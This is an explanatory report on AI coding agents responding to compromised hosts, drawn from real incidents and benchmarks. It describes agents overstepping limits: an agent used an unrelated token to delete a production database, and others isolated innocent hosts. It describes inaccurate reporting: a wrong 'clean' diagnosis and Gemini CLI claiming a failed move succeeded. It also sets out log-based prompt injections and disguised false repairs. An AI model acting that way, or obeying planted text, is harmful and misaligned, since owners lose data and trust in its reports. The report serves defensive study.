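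FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* is one of the best-documented accounts of agents helping on live machines. It includes an engineer's conversation with Claude Code. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies the engineer as Callum McMahon.

On 24 March 2026 at 10:52 UTC, someone uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM, a Python package that many AI developers use, to the public package index PyPI. Six minutes later, McMahon's code editor, Cursor, downloaded it automatically because one of its add-ons depended on it. About 11,000 Python processes slowed his laptop drastically. He forced it to shut down, restarted it and asked Claude Code what had happened.

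Claude's first answer was wrong. It said the encoded commands McMahon had seen were "not malware" and that one of its own sessions had probably got stuck in a loop. It reported no persistence mechanisms and called the machine "clean after reboot". It also suggested limiting the number of processes his account could start. Like slowing the processor in the Codex case, that would have treated the symptom, and it might have made things worse by keeping the laptop usable while the malware ran.

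McMahon typed in the start of one of the encoded commands from a photograph of his screen. Claude decoded it but did not change its explanation. When he asked it to continue investigating, it gave an editor update as the cause. At 11:40, 27 minutes after the investigation began, a search of the installed packages for the encoded text found a file called litellm_init.pth, and Claude revised its conclusion.

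Python runs the code in such a file whenever it starts. The malicious code launched a second Python process, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on until the laptop stopped responding. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* calls the loop a bug in the malware. Without that bug, the malware could have collected McMahon's keys with no symptoms for him to notice.

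From then on, Claude was very useful. It explained what the code did and listed the secrets McMahon should assume were stolen, including his login keys, his cloud credentials and the passwords in several .env files. It checked his company's Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers that the malware could also attack, and found no sign of it. It also downloaded the package again inside an isolated container, without running it, and confirmed that PyPI was still distributing the malware. It gave McMahon the address for PyPI's security team, and he wrote to them at about noon. A public warning followed at 12:02.

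FutureSearch's timeline shows 72 minutes between the upload of the package and the first posts on Reddit. FutureSearch describes this as the time from the first symptom to public disclosure, so the response was faster than the figure suggests. McMahon isn't a security researcher, and on his own he would probably have needed much longer to find the file and work out what it did. His persistence was just as important, since he writes that it took "healthy skepticism" to get Claude to look for malice. A user who accepted the first answer would have gone back to work with the file still in the cache and the attacker still holding the keys.

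This is a single success that its author chose to publish, so it shows that an agent can speed up a live response but not how often agents do. The incident was also easier to handle than the one on the Linux machine in the Codex case, because the restart had stopped the malware and no attacker seems to have been working against the clean-up.

The first clean-up was incomplete. Claude had deleted both copies of the malicious file from the package cache. The malware had also tried to install another persistence mechanism but left only an empty file, apparently because the forced shutdown interrupted it. But when McMahon next opened Cursor, it triggered the malicious package again, and he had to ask Claude to recheck that the files were gone. FutureSearch doesn't explain how this happened. Most likely the editor still had the add-on that depended on LiteLLM, and either used another cached copy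 or downloaded a new one. Opening the editor under supervision, with the network off, would have been a good test of the repair.

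## Whether the agent can believe what a compromised host shows it

Claude Code called McMahon's laptop "clean after reboot" because it misread accurate output. The malicious file was among the installed packages, where an ordinary search later found it. Some compromised machines produce false output, so reading it more carefully doesn't help.

The argument for distrusting a compromised host is short:

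1. A coding agent learns about the host from the output of commands that run on it.
2. An attacker who controls the host can change that output.
3. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that the host is clean.

Most agents depend on command output, but their owners can give them other sources of information. The developer in the Codex case heard the fans, and a falsified process list wouldn't have changed that noise. Some agents can read the hosting provider's traffic records, which an attacker on the host can't edit.

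An attacker's privileges determine how much of the output they can change. An attacker with root access can alter any program on the machine, including the kernel. An attacker with only the developer's account can't alter the kernel, but a coding agent usually runs under that account. Codex, for example, loaded a saved copy of the user's shell settings before running one of its commands, and such settings can make a familiar command name start a different program.

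A clean result is weaker evidence the more often the check misses real compromises. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 50% chance that a machine is compromised, and a check always gives a clean result on a clean machine. If the check misses 10% of compromises, a clean result lowers the chance to about 9%. If a rootkit makes it miss 90%, the chance falls only to about 47%. A positive result is much more informative, because attackers seldom have a reason to plant malware that they want found.

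### Output that leaves things out

Attackers can falsify output at several levels. The simplest method is to replace a program, for example with a version of `ps` that omits one process. Using a copy of `ps` from a clean machine avoids this problem. Attackers can also use a preloaded library, which the system loads into programs as they start, to filter the information those programs receive. This doesn't affect a tool with all its libraries built in.

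A rootkit in the kernel filters the information every program gets from the kernel, so bringing new tools doesn't help much. It can be a kernel module, which extends the kernel, or use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, mostly for monitoring. Elastic's *Illuminating VoidLink* describes a rootkit that combines both, which it says is rare.

The malware in the Arch User Repository, Wake's example from June 2026, included an eBPF rootkit. Attackers had adopted abandoned packages and edited the build instructions, so anyone who built one also ran a credential stealer. According to The Hacker News (2026), the rootkit is optional and early accounts exaggerated it. When the malware ran as an ordinary user, it installed a service in that user's configuration folder and had no rootkit to hide it.

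Sandfly Security's *Linux Scales eBPF Rootkit Detection and Analysis* (2026) shows what an investigator sees when the rootkit does load. Sandfly, which sells Linux security software, ran the malware and examined the machine from the command line. The main program was running as process 764, but `ps` didn't list it. `ps` builds its list by reading /proc, where the kernel shows a directory for each process. The rootkit removed its own entries from what the kernel returned, so they were also missing when Sandfly listed /proc directly.

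The rootkit left other evidence, though. Sandfly's analyst requested /proc/764 by name and found that it existed. A list of network connections showed two to the anonymity network Tor, with no owning process named. A standard tool for inspecting eBPF showed tables called hidden_pids, hidden_names and hidden_inodes. The malware's program file was also visible on the disk.

An agent could run these checks itself by looking up every possible process number directly and comparing the results with the list, after excluding threads, which the list normally omits. But Sandfly's analyst already had the number 764 from the company's own scanner, and the test doesn't show whether a coding agent would think to make the comparison.

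Wake advises investigators not to trust the output of `ps`, `ls` and `ss` on its own, and to compare several independent views, for example by listing kernel modules, running rootkit scanners and examining /proc. Some of these would have failed on Sandfly's machine, because an eBPF program isn't a module and the listing of /proc had the same gap as `ps`. VoidLink's module also removes traces of itself. These views all depend on the same kernel, so they are less independent than they look. Wake also recommends a monitor that records kernel events as they happen. This is better, as long as the monitor was running before the attack and sends its records to another machine.

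There is some truth to the objection that most attackers are too careless for any of this to matter. Sandfly's findings suggest that the rootkit's author hid the processes but didn't bother to disguise the names of the tables. The miners in the Codex case don't seem to have used a rootkit at all, and The Hacker News calls it unusual to find one attached to a smash-and-grab stealer. An owner should therefore let an agent search the host, since the search takes little effort and will often find something.

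An empty result doesn't necessarily mean the host is clean. Published cases come mostly from intrusions that somebody noticed, so they over-represent careless attackers. An attacker also needs little skill to hide when the malware comes with a rootkit, as it did in the Arch packages. Sandfly points out that an attacker could easily rename the incriminating tables.

The Hacker News advises assuming that the rootkit is present on a machine where one of the packages ran as root, and reinstalling from trusted media. That seems right, because reinstalling a developer's machine might take a day, and even a longer search of the running system would never give the same confidence.

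### Text that the agent obeys

Complete output can also mislead an agent if it contains a prompt injection, which is text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. Programs often log the contents of requests they reject, so someone without access to a server can put such text in its logs by sending a request that fails.

Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, tested this on models acting as debugging agents for cloud services. The benchmark has 42 texts in five categories: application logs, error reports, software build output, account activity records, and logs from short-lived cloud functions. Ten are harmless controls and 32 contain a planted command. Some of the attacks are obvious, while others look like a standard repair from a company's own handbook. Each of eight models received every attack five times under each set of instructions, or 160 trials per model per set. The harness intercepted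 the commands, so none ran.

In the "active" condition, the instructions allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems. In the "passive" condition, they required it to report its findings without fixing anything. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model issued a command of the kind shown.

| Model | Planted command, active | Any dangerous command, active | Planted command, passive |
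|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2 | 99.4 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8 | 88.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.5 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1 | 41.2 | 0.6 |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6 | 57.5 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 0.0 |

The planted command counts only if the model copied it exactly and issued it before any other dangerous command, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's count of zero is less reassuring than it looks. Sonnet recognised an injection in 72% of the active trials but issued a dangerous command of its own in 19%. It issued no dangerous commands in the harmless controls, so the planted text probably influenced it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then issued the rest of it, which would still have changed a live setting.

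Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands in 18% of trials on the harmless controls, slightly more than the 15.6% on the attacks. Llama did so in 44% of the control trials. Some of the controls were reports of resolved incidents that listed the repairs already made. Shah included them to see whether models would repeat old commands, which can do damage even with no attacker involved.

Filters that scan text for injections helped little. Microsoft's filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, though both flagged the same commands when they appeared without the surrounding log format. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect tool call results.

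Shah wrote the benchmark's attacks by hand, classified commands as dangerous by matching text patterns, and gave the models unrestricted tools that a commercial product might not offer. The models date from April 2026 or earlier. Still, the spread from 0% to 86% is too large for these limits to explain, so the choice of model matters.

### Why a false repair is persuasive

In LogJack, obvious attacks were less effective than disguised ones. GPT-4o resisted one obvious attack in all five trials but obeyed a disguised one in all five. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar pattern. AIOps is the use of AI to operate computer systems, including diagnosing and repairing faults.

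The attacker has no access to the system and doesn't know which model the agent uses. The attacker uses an automated tool to send malformed requests to a public website, so that their text ends up in the error logs. The flood of errors sets off an alert, which starts the agent. The agent then reads the logs and finds a false explanation of the errors and a matching repair, such as reverting a program to an older version with a known flaw.

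Pasquini and colleagues tried this on three realistic applications with two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials in total. The agent proposed the attacker's repair in about 90% of them. Even the more resistant agent design with the newer GPT-4.1 did so in 82% of its trials. A third model judged whether each proposal matched the attacker's repair, and the researchers found no errors when they checked 20 of its decisions by hand.

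Ten conventional injections, which were explicit instructions for the agent to do something other than its task, failed every time in the setting where the disguised attack worked best. The agent identified the text as malicious in more than half of those trials. The disguised attack probably works because it helps the agent finish its assigned task, so the agent has no conflict to notice.

A human reviewer might not notice either. The agents often added accurate details that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the web server, to the false diagnosis, which made the harmful repair look better researched than it was.

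Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield. Before deployment, a tool sends requests containing a harmless marker and searches the logs for it to find the fields that outsiders can write to. When the agent later reads a log, AIOpsShield replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still link errors involving the same user. When the researchers repeated their attacks, none succeeded.

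This defence works well for ordinary faults but much less well on a compromised host. It relies on the attacker being an outsider who can fill in only certain fields. Someone with control of the host can write whole log entries, rename files and processes, or leave a note in a scheduled job. The defence also removes text supplied by outsiders because it rarely helps to explain a fault. In an intrusion, however, the attacker's request may be the best evidence of how they got in.

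### When the agent only gives advice

An attacker may only want an agent to report that nothing is wrong, so taking away its ability to run commands doesn't solve the problem. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) gave GPT-4o mini synthetic security logs and asked it to classify events, summarise them or recommend a response. They tested four styles of injection against four levels of defence on all three tasks. Each of the 48 combinations used 200 log entries, 120 of them malicious.

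Orders to ignore previous instructions never got a malicious event classified as harmless, but false claims of authority, written as if by a security administrator, did so 68% of the time when the model had no defences. The model was most vulnerable when writing summaries. Text that imitated the end of the log and an official verdict led it to omit or play down the attack in 96% of cases. These summaries rarely used the word "benign", so a program checking for that word would have missed nearly all of the failures.

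Wrapping each field in tags and telling the model that the contents were untrusted lowered the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 17.3%. The strongest defence also restricted the model to a few fixed answers, which lowered the rate to 11.8%. But in the classification task, attacks that used false claims of authority succeeded 33% of the time with the fixed answers, compared with 15% with the tags alone.

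These results come from one small model, and a current one might do much better. Pandey and Bhujang also give a reason to be cautious about old results. Their simulated analyst, built from the earlier research, predicted that direct orders would succeed 92% of the time in classification, but the real model's figure was 0%. The more lasting finding is probably that a summary can fail unnoticed, because someone who reads only the summary can't tell what it left out.

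### The agent's own settings and credentials

An attacker may be able to reach the login token, settings, standing instructions and past conversations that an agent stores on a compromised machine. The Arch malware collected access tokens for OpenAI and ChatGPT along with the usual keys. A stolen token may let the attacker use the owner's account from another machine, so the owner needs to revoke it like any other credential.

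The same malware installed a script that imitates sudo and records the password. If the machine runs this script instead of the real sudo, an owner who enters the password to give the agent administrator rights during the clean-up may reveal it to the attacker.

Malware also uses the agent's settings to stay active on a machine. Claude Code supports hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that adds such a hook to a project's settings. The hook runs with the agent's full permissions before the user types anything, and it restarts the credential stealer. The worm also adds a task that runs when someone opens the project folder in the code editor VS Code.

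Other cases followed the same pattern in 2026. *Your agents answer to Hades* (Fogel, 2026) reports a worm that used a stolen GitHub token to add settings files for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code to every repository its victim could change. It reached 73 Microsoft repositories in June. *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (WorkOS, 2026) describes a similar worm that an attacker spread in August through keyv, a family of JavaScript packages. That worm added its files to every branch (a parallel version of the project) it could reach, so cleaning only the current branch would leave the others infected.

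Endor Labs describes malware that registers a malicious server to provide tools to Claude Code, Cursor and two other assistants, then uses prompt injection to manipulate them.

An owner who opens the agent to get help may start the malware. Reinstalling the agent first isn't enough. Phoenix Security's *Miasma. The Worm That Lives Inside Your AI Tools* explains that the settings file survives reinstallation, so the worm runs again in the next session. The owner should inspect the settings with a plain text viewer before starting the agent, or start the agent on another machine.

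The agent's memory needs the same care. An attacker who can edit the file of lasting rules that Claude Code loads every session could add an instruction to ignore a certain folder. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an experiment that required no intruder on the machine. The agent read one manipulated product page, saved the hidden instructions to its memory and later recalled them on other websites.

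### Working from outside the host

In SecRespond, Wang and colleagues ran the agent on a clean machine and gave it a copy of the compromised disk, which deals with the most problems at once. The rootkit isn't running on the clean machine, so it can't filter the list of files, and the agent's credentials stay off the compromised host. Someone still has to make the copy safely, because a copying program on the host reads the disk through a kernel the attacker controls. A cloud provider can usually take a snapshot from outside the host, and a laptop's owner can shut it down and start it from a clean USB stick before copying the disk.

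A disk copy of a machine infected with the Arch malware would include the program file, the service that restarts it and both copies of the false sudo script that Sandfly found. It wouldn't include the hidden processes, the connections to Tor or the eBPF tables, which exist only while the machine is running. The passwords the false script collected might also be missing, because it saved them under /tmp, which Arch and some other Linux systems keep in memory by default.

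A disk copy would probably be enough to detect this malware, but not malware that runs only in memory. If the owner can't save the memory before shutting down, a list of processes and connections is better than nothing, even though a rootkit may have removed entries from it.

Copied files can still be dangerous on a clean machine. If the owner starts the agent inside a copied project folder, it may load the attacker's settings and run the hook in them. Check Point Research demonstrated that a hook in a project's Claude Code settings could run a command without asking, while the session looked normal. It's safer to start the agent in an empty folder, give it read-only access to the copy and block its internet access, except for the connection to its model.

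Comparing the host with outside records, such as the provider's traffic data, works only if the attacker has left at least one source uncorrupted. Researchers sometimes assume that such a source exists, as *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does explicitly. A company with EDR software and central logs may meet that condition, but someone with a single rented server may have only the provider's traffic graph, which is still worth checking.

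Outside records can also be misleading. *HunterAgent* (2026) presents a system that reconstructs attacks from logs. In one test, forged network records added by the attacker lowered the system's precision by 8.7 percentage points, even though it compared several sources. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes that a cloud provider's logs preserve file names and browser descriptions exactly as the attacker chose them. Storing a log elsewhere to protect it from later editing doesn't remove an instruction already planted in it.

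*Agentic Cloud Decoys* therefore recommends separating fields set by the provider from fields a visitor can write, and marking the visitor's text as data before the model reads it. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness label each piece of text with its source as soon as a command returns. The harness has to add the label because an attacker can write a false one into the text. In one study they cite, a single planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs the check should have flagged. Their design also assumes that the attacker can't modify the harness, which is hard to guarantee when the agent runs on the compromised host.

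Labels reduce the risk that the agent will obey a planted command, but Pandey and Bhujang's results suggest that they won't remove it. A simple further precaution is to instruct the agent to report before anyone lets it repair anything. With that instruction, seven of the eight models in LogJack issued the planted command in less than 2% of trials, but Llama still issued it in 30%, so limits on what the agent can execute are safer than an instruction alone. Whoever reads the report should ask for the source of each proposed repair. If the only source is a sentence in a log on the compromised host, they shouldn't carry out the repair until they have confirmed the diagnosis some other way.

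## Acting without knowing the environment

An agent can read accurate output, identify the malware correctly and still do damage, because a correct diagnosis doesn't settle what a change will break. Before stopping a process, deleting a file or revoking a key, a responder needs to know:

- what the component does
- what depends on it
- who owns it, meaning who can confirm that it belongs there
- what else shares it, such as a second server that uses the same disk or key
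- what the attacker will do next.

### What a shell can reveal

| What the responder needs to know | What a shell usually shows | What it usually doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| What the component does | The program file, its arguments, open files and connections | Why the business runs it |
| What depends on it | Services that declare a dependency, and programs connected to it now | A partner's system that connects once a month |
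| Who owns it | The account it runs under, perhaps a name in a comment | The person who can say whether it is legitimate |
| What else shares it | Other processes on the same machine | Other machines that use the same disk, key or database |
| What the attacker will do next | Scripts and scheduled jobs already on the disk | Commands still to come from the attacker's server |

A shell shows the present state of one machine, so most gaps in an agent's knowledge concern other machines, other times and people. Nelson and colleagues recommend that organisations fill these gaps in advance with automatically updated inventories of hardware, software and services, records of who owns which data, and an understanding of how assets depend on each other and who outside the organisation relies on them.

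An agent can use such an inventory if someone provides it. A developer with one rented server rarely has an inventory, but a single page listing what the server runs, and for whom, would contain most of the same information. The page should be stored off the server, because an attacker on the server could edit it.

### A miner or the monthly billing

Suppose an owner asks an agent at 02:20 on the first of the month why a server is slow. A process called rt-batch is using nearly all of the processor. The agent's first three checks don't help much:

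1. The package manager has no record of the program. That is typical of a miner, but also of any program that the company wrote itself.
2. A scheduled job started it at 02:00, which fits a persistence mechanism and a billing run equally well.
3. It has an encrypted connection to an outside address, which could belong to a mining pool or a payment company.

A list of the process's open files is more useful. A billing job would probably have the customer database open and be writing invoices, and a miner has little reason to touch either. The agent could also look for output from the first of last month. An agent with a shell can therefore often establish what a component does if it makes these checks instead of stopping at "unknown program, high processor use". Even then, an attacker could have added a miner to the real billing program.

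If the evidence stays unclear, the agent has to consider what harm a mistake would do. Killing a billing run halfway may leave some customers charged without a record, and restarting it may charge them twice. Pausing the run can also cause harm, even though the agent can resume it, because the paused job may keep a lock on the customer table and make the website hang.

Whether the agent should kill a suspicious process at once depends heavily on what each mistake would cost. In an invented example, interrupting a real billing run costs $5,000 to sort out, and leaving a miner running for the hour it takes to reach the owner costs $10. Killing the process immediately is then the better choice only if the chance that it is the billing job is below about 0.2%. If the process might also be copying customer data, so that waiting the hour costs $1,000, the threshold rises to about 17%. The agent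 seldom knows either cost, while the owner usually knows at least the cost of interrupting billing.

### How readily agents act

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) uses a simulation, with no real machines or malware, to test whether agents check a target before they act on it. In an episode of up to 15 steps, the agent can search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate a host, block a domain or reset a user's account. A second language model plays the attacker within a fixed sequence: a phishing email, use of the stolen password, a move to another machine, access to data and an attempt to send it out. The attacker keeps advancing unless the agent contains the intrusion.

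Barnes ran four models through 40 episodes each and used these measures, among others:

- The containment rate is the share of episodes in which the agent took at least one containment action.
- The false-positive rate is the share of episodes in which it took at least one wrong containment action.
- The evidence-gated action rate is the share of containment actions before which the agent had fetched trusted evidence about the target.
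- The time to first containment is the number of the step at which the agent first took such an action.

| Model | Containment rate (%) | False-positive rate (%) | Evidence-gated actions (%) | First containment (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 82.5 | 37.5 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5 | 65.0 | 54.2 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 75.0 | 57.5 | 42.9 | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5 | 45.0 | 39.2 | 10.6 |

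All four models took between 0.42 and 0.44 wrong containment actions for each correct one, or roughly three for every seven, so GPT-5.2's false-positive rate of 82.5% is not the share of its actions that were wrong. Barnes reports that the models always identified the real threat when they acted. A typical failure was therefore to contain the right target and some innocent ones too, which could take down working services in a real company.

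Barnes considers Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly calibrated because it waited longer and acted less often. The paper's figures only partly support this. Sonnet took a wrong action in 72% of the episodes where it acted, compared with 70% for DeepSeek, 77% for Gemini and 82.5% for GPT-5.2. Much of Sonnet's advantage came from taking no containment action in 15 of the 40 episodes, although each one simulated an attack. Sonnet also read more logs, waiting until about step 11 to act, but it had checked the target before only 39% of its actions.

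GPT-5.2 typically began containment before the attacker had moved to a second machine, which is when a responder would want to begin. The problem was that it also contained other things at the same time.

The overall score in OpenSec is a poor guide to which agent to trust. It limits the penalty for wrong actions and does not penalize failing to contain the attack, and the two models that acted most often got the two highest scores. A small model that Barnes trained on the same scoring still took a wrong action in 70% of episodes.

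The scenarios also contained prompt injections, and those written to fit their context worked best. In 15–25% of the cases, depending on the model, the agent issued a command with a detail that appeared only in the planted text, such as the name of a host. If the command isolates a host, the attacker has chosen which of the victim's machines goes offline.

These results are good evidence that agents with the power to contain an attack often hit the wrong targets as well, but weaker evidence of how often this would happen in practice. GPT-5.2 made a wrong move in 33 of 40 episodes and Sonnet in 18. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, but it could easily explain the differences between models with neighbouring scores. Barnes lists only 20 evaluation scenarios at the difficulty used, so some of the 40 episodes may be repeats. The instructions named every containment tool and gave examples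 of how to use each one, which may have encouraged the models to use them. Barnes didn't test any human analysts, and all four models now have successors.

### The deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, with no intruder involved, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the one customers were using.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Crane, writes that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway. In a file unrelated to the task, it found an API token, a credential that lets programs give Railway instructions. Railway carried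 out its single deletion request without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production data. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups, though Railway later recovered the data.

Most of this comes from Crane's account, but Railway confirms the central facts. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the agent found a token on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account, and used it to delete a production volume. The two disagree about who was at fault for the token's broad access. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed but admits that Railway didn't make the right choice obvious.

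When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what led to the command, because the model composed it after the event. The claim about the missing check is more useful because it can be checked against a log of the session.

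The agent didn't know what else shared the volume. Listing the files on the developer's machine wouldn't have shown this. Railway's interface probably would have, and the agent already had a token that gave it access.

Abdelwahab argues that a human knows the difference between production and staging, while an agent often doesn't, though this may overestimate humans. Eleven days earlier, a customer had posted *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026) on Railway's support forum. The customer had tried to resolve a conflict between two volumes by deleting one with the same type of request, but chose the one with the production data. It's unclear from the post whether an agent was involved. Either way, it's easy to pick the wrong volume under pressure, and immediate deletion leaves no time to notice the mistake.

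The same sequence could easily occur while an agent is cleaning up a compromised host. Once the owner has revoked the stolen keys, any service still using one will fail with a credential error much like the one in the PocketOS case. An agent looking for malware also reads many configuration files, and some will contain tokens. Clean-up normally involves deletion, so a harmful deletion would stand out less than it did at PocketOS.

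### Commands that had not worked

An agent also needs to know whether its own last command succeeded. In 2025 a user trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, asked it to rename a folder and move the files into a new subfolder. The user's post is gone, but Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, describes what happened:

1. The agent tried to create the subfolder. The command failed, but the agent treated it as successful.
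2. It moved the files one at a time to the folder that didn't exist, which destroyed them.
3. It listed the original folder, found it empty and reported that this stage of the work was complete.

On Linux, for example, `mv report.txt archive` renames the file to "archive" if no such folder exists, instead of failing. The next file moved the same way is also renamed to "archive" and overwrites the first, and so on until only the last one is left. Something like this probably happened to the Gemini user.

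The agent's final check could not show whether the move had worked, because the original folder would have been empty either way. Listing the destination would have exposed the problem, and the best time to do it was after moving the first file.

The same error could do serious harm in an intrusion. An agent that tries to move twenty suspicious files into a quarantine folder that doesn't exist might destroy nineteen of them, including the only copies of the attacker's tools. One safeguard is to end the destination name with a slash, as in `quarantine/`, because the Linux command then fails if the folder is missing.

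Vanlightly describes the general problem as drift between the agent's internal picture and the real state of the system, and doubts that an agent whose picture has drifted should try to repair its own damage. An attacker on a live system is another source of drift. A scheduled job that the agent removed may be back a minute later. The agent therefore has to check the system again before each step that relies on an earlier one, even when the earlier command worked.

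### With root and without it

Codex tried to clean the developer's machine without root access, and Huntress blamed this for some of what Codex missed. Giving an agent root access removes that limit but makes its mistakes more dangerous.

An ordinary Linux account usually can't read root's personal scheduled jobs and accepted login keys, or the files that other users' processes have open. On the servers that Wang and colleagues compromised, an agent without root access would normally have missed both the start-up line and the extra login key. Worse, it might report that it had found nothing without mentioning what it couldn't read.

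With root access, the agent can see and remove all of these, but a wrong path in a delete command can destroy other users' files or stop the machine from starting. A successful prompt injection gives the attacker the same power. Without root access, much of the system is out of reach for both the agent and the attacker.

One safeguard is to let the agent inspect the system without being able to change it, for example by giving it a copy of the disk. If the agent has to work on the live host, the owner can let it run only selected read commands as root. The choice of commands matters because some can do more than read. `find`, for example, can also delete files or start other programs, so an agent that can run it freely as root effectively has full root access.

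Read access can also be dangerous, as the PocketOS case shows. The agent needed only a token to destroy the database, not root access, and it got the token by reading a file. An agent that can read every file on a server can read all the credentials stored there, and may be able to use them on other machines that the owner never meant it to access. Blocking the agent's network access, except to its model, prevents most such use. The owner can then grant permission to make changes separately, for one repair at a time.

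### Why the order of actions matters

An attacker may react to being investigated, unlike a billing job. The five agencies warn against blocking servers and resetting passwords too early because the attacker could notice and adapt. Malware can also react without anyone watching, as Actor B's script did when it reinstalled what Codex had removed.

Malware can also react by destroying data. The 2012 edition of NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* gave the example of a malicious process that regularly contacts another machine. When a responder disconnects the host, the contact fails, and the process overwrites or encrypts the disk. The guide cited no actual case, but recent malware works in much the same way.

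GitLab (2025) analysed a version of the Shai-Hulud worm that spread by infecting packages on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. The worm sent out stolen data through GitHub. If it lost access to both GitHub and npm, it overwrote and deleted the user's files. Datadog Security Labs independently reports the same behaviour.

Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* describes a later version of the malware, from May 2026, that checked every 60 seconds whether a stolen GitHub token still worked and deleted the user's home directory if the owner had revoked it. Akamai confirms this. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* reports a similar trigger in a ready-made attack toolkit, so other attackers can probably add one with little effort.

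Marinho's *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (2026) explains that when GitHub rejected the token, the keyv worm of August 2026 ran a command that the attacker could change remotely. Nobody could know in advance whether the command would wipe the disk, reinstall the malware or do nothing.

| Malware | What sets it off | What happens | If the owner disconnects the host first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | Losing access to both GitHub and npm | It destroys the user's files | This may set it off |
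| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | The stolen GitHub token stops working | It deletes the home directory | Probably safe while the host stays offline |
| keyv worm, August 2026 | The stolen GitHub token stops working | It runs a command of the attacker's choice | Safe, according to Marinho |

Disconnecting the host stops the keyv malware because it waits for GitHub to reject the token, and a disconnected machine can't receive that rejection. Marinho recommends isolating the host, copying the evidence, removing the program watching the token and the other malware, and only then revoking the credentials. After that, the owner should look for anything the attacker did with them. Marinho also recommends rebuilding any build server that ran the malware.

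This order leaves the attacker, who already has copies of the tokens, free to use them from elsewhere while the owner cleans up. By Marinho's reasoning, the owner could revoke the tokens from another computer as soon as the host is offline, as long as the host stays offline until someone has removed the malware. Marinho doesn't suggest this shortcut, and it could fail if a second infected machine holds the same token, or if the "isolation" is only a web filter that answers blocked requests with an error page, because the malware might respond to that error as if it came from GitHub.

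Infinum prepared for the May attack by telling all its engineers not to revoke tokens or kill processes on their own. It then used its device-management software to search every machine for traces of the malware. It found no infections, so it never had to test the rest of its plan.

An agent could easily make the mistake of revoking a stolen token at once, since this is standard advice and a model trained before these attacks would have had little reason to hesitate. But an agent could also be quite useful, because the disk holds some evidence of what the attacker plans to do next. The keyv malware stored its command and the stolen token in a folder called gh-token-monitor. An agent told to read the program behind every background service before changing anything would have a fair chance of noticing the trap. It could not rely on the service's description, "GitHub Token Validity Monitor",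 which sounds like an ordinary developer tool.

An agent that runs on the compromised host usually needs the internet to reach its model, so it can't take the host fully offline and then continue the clean-up. Somebody has to either disconnect the host from outside and continue with an agent on another machine, or leave open only the connection to the model's provider.

Because of the November 2025 malware, disconnecting first is not the right advice in every case. If the owner suspects similar malware, freezing the whole machine from outside is safer because a frozen program can't react. Many cloud providers allow this. Cutting the power to a laptop has a similar effect but erases the contents of memory. Marinho advises against it for that reason, but an owner with no backups may care more about the files.

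Such traps still seem to be uncommon, and none of GitLab, Infinum or Marinho reports one actually wiping a machine. Key theft is far better documented, and waiting gives the attacker more time to steal keys. If a rented server is running an ordinary miner and there is no sign of a program watching the connection, disconnecting the server promptly is probably still the better choice.

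## Which actions need a person's approval

Disconnecting a suspicious server, freezing it or leaving it running can each be a mistake, depending on what the malware does next. With an approval gate, a person makes these decisions.

### What counts as a gate

A full description of a gate states who decides, what they can see when they decide, and what stops the action if they refuse.

The most detailed official advice on which actions need a person's approval is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, wrote it with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

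In one of the guidance's examples, an organisation lets an agent write anywhere in the file system so that it can install updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The insider isn't in the group with authority over those systems, but the agent does both because its own permissions allow the deletion and nothing checks the insider's. The guidance also recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. An agent that decides when to ask won't ask about a dangerous command that it wrongly considers safe.

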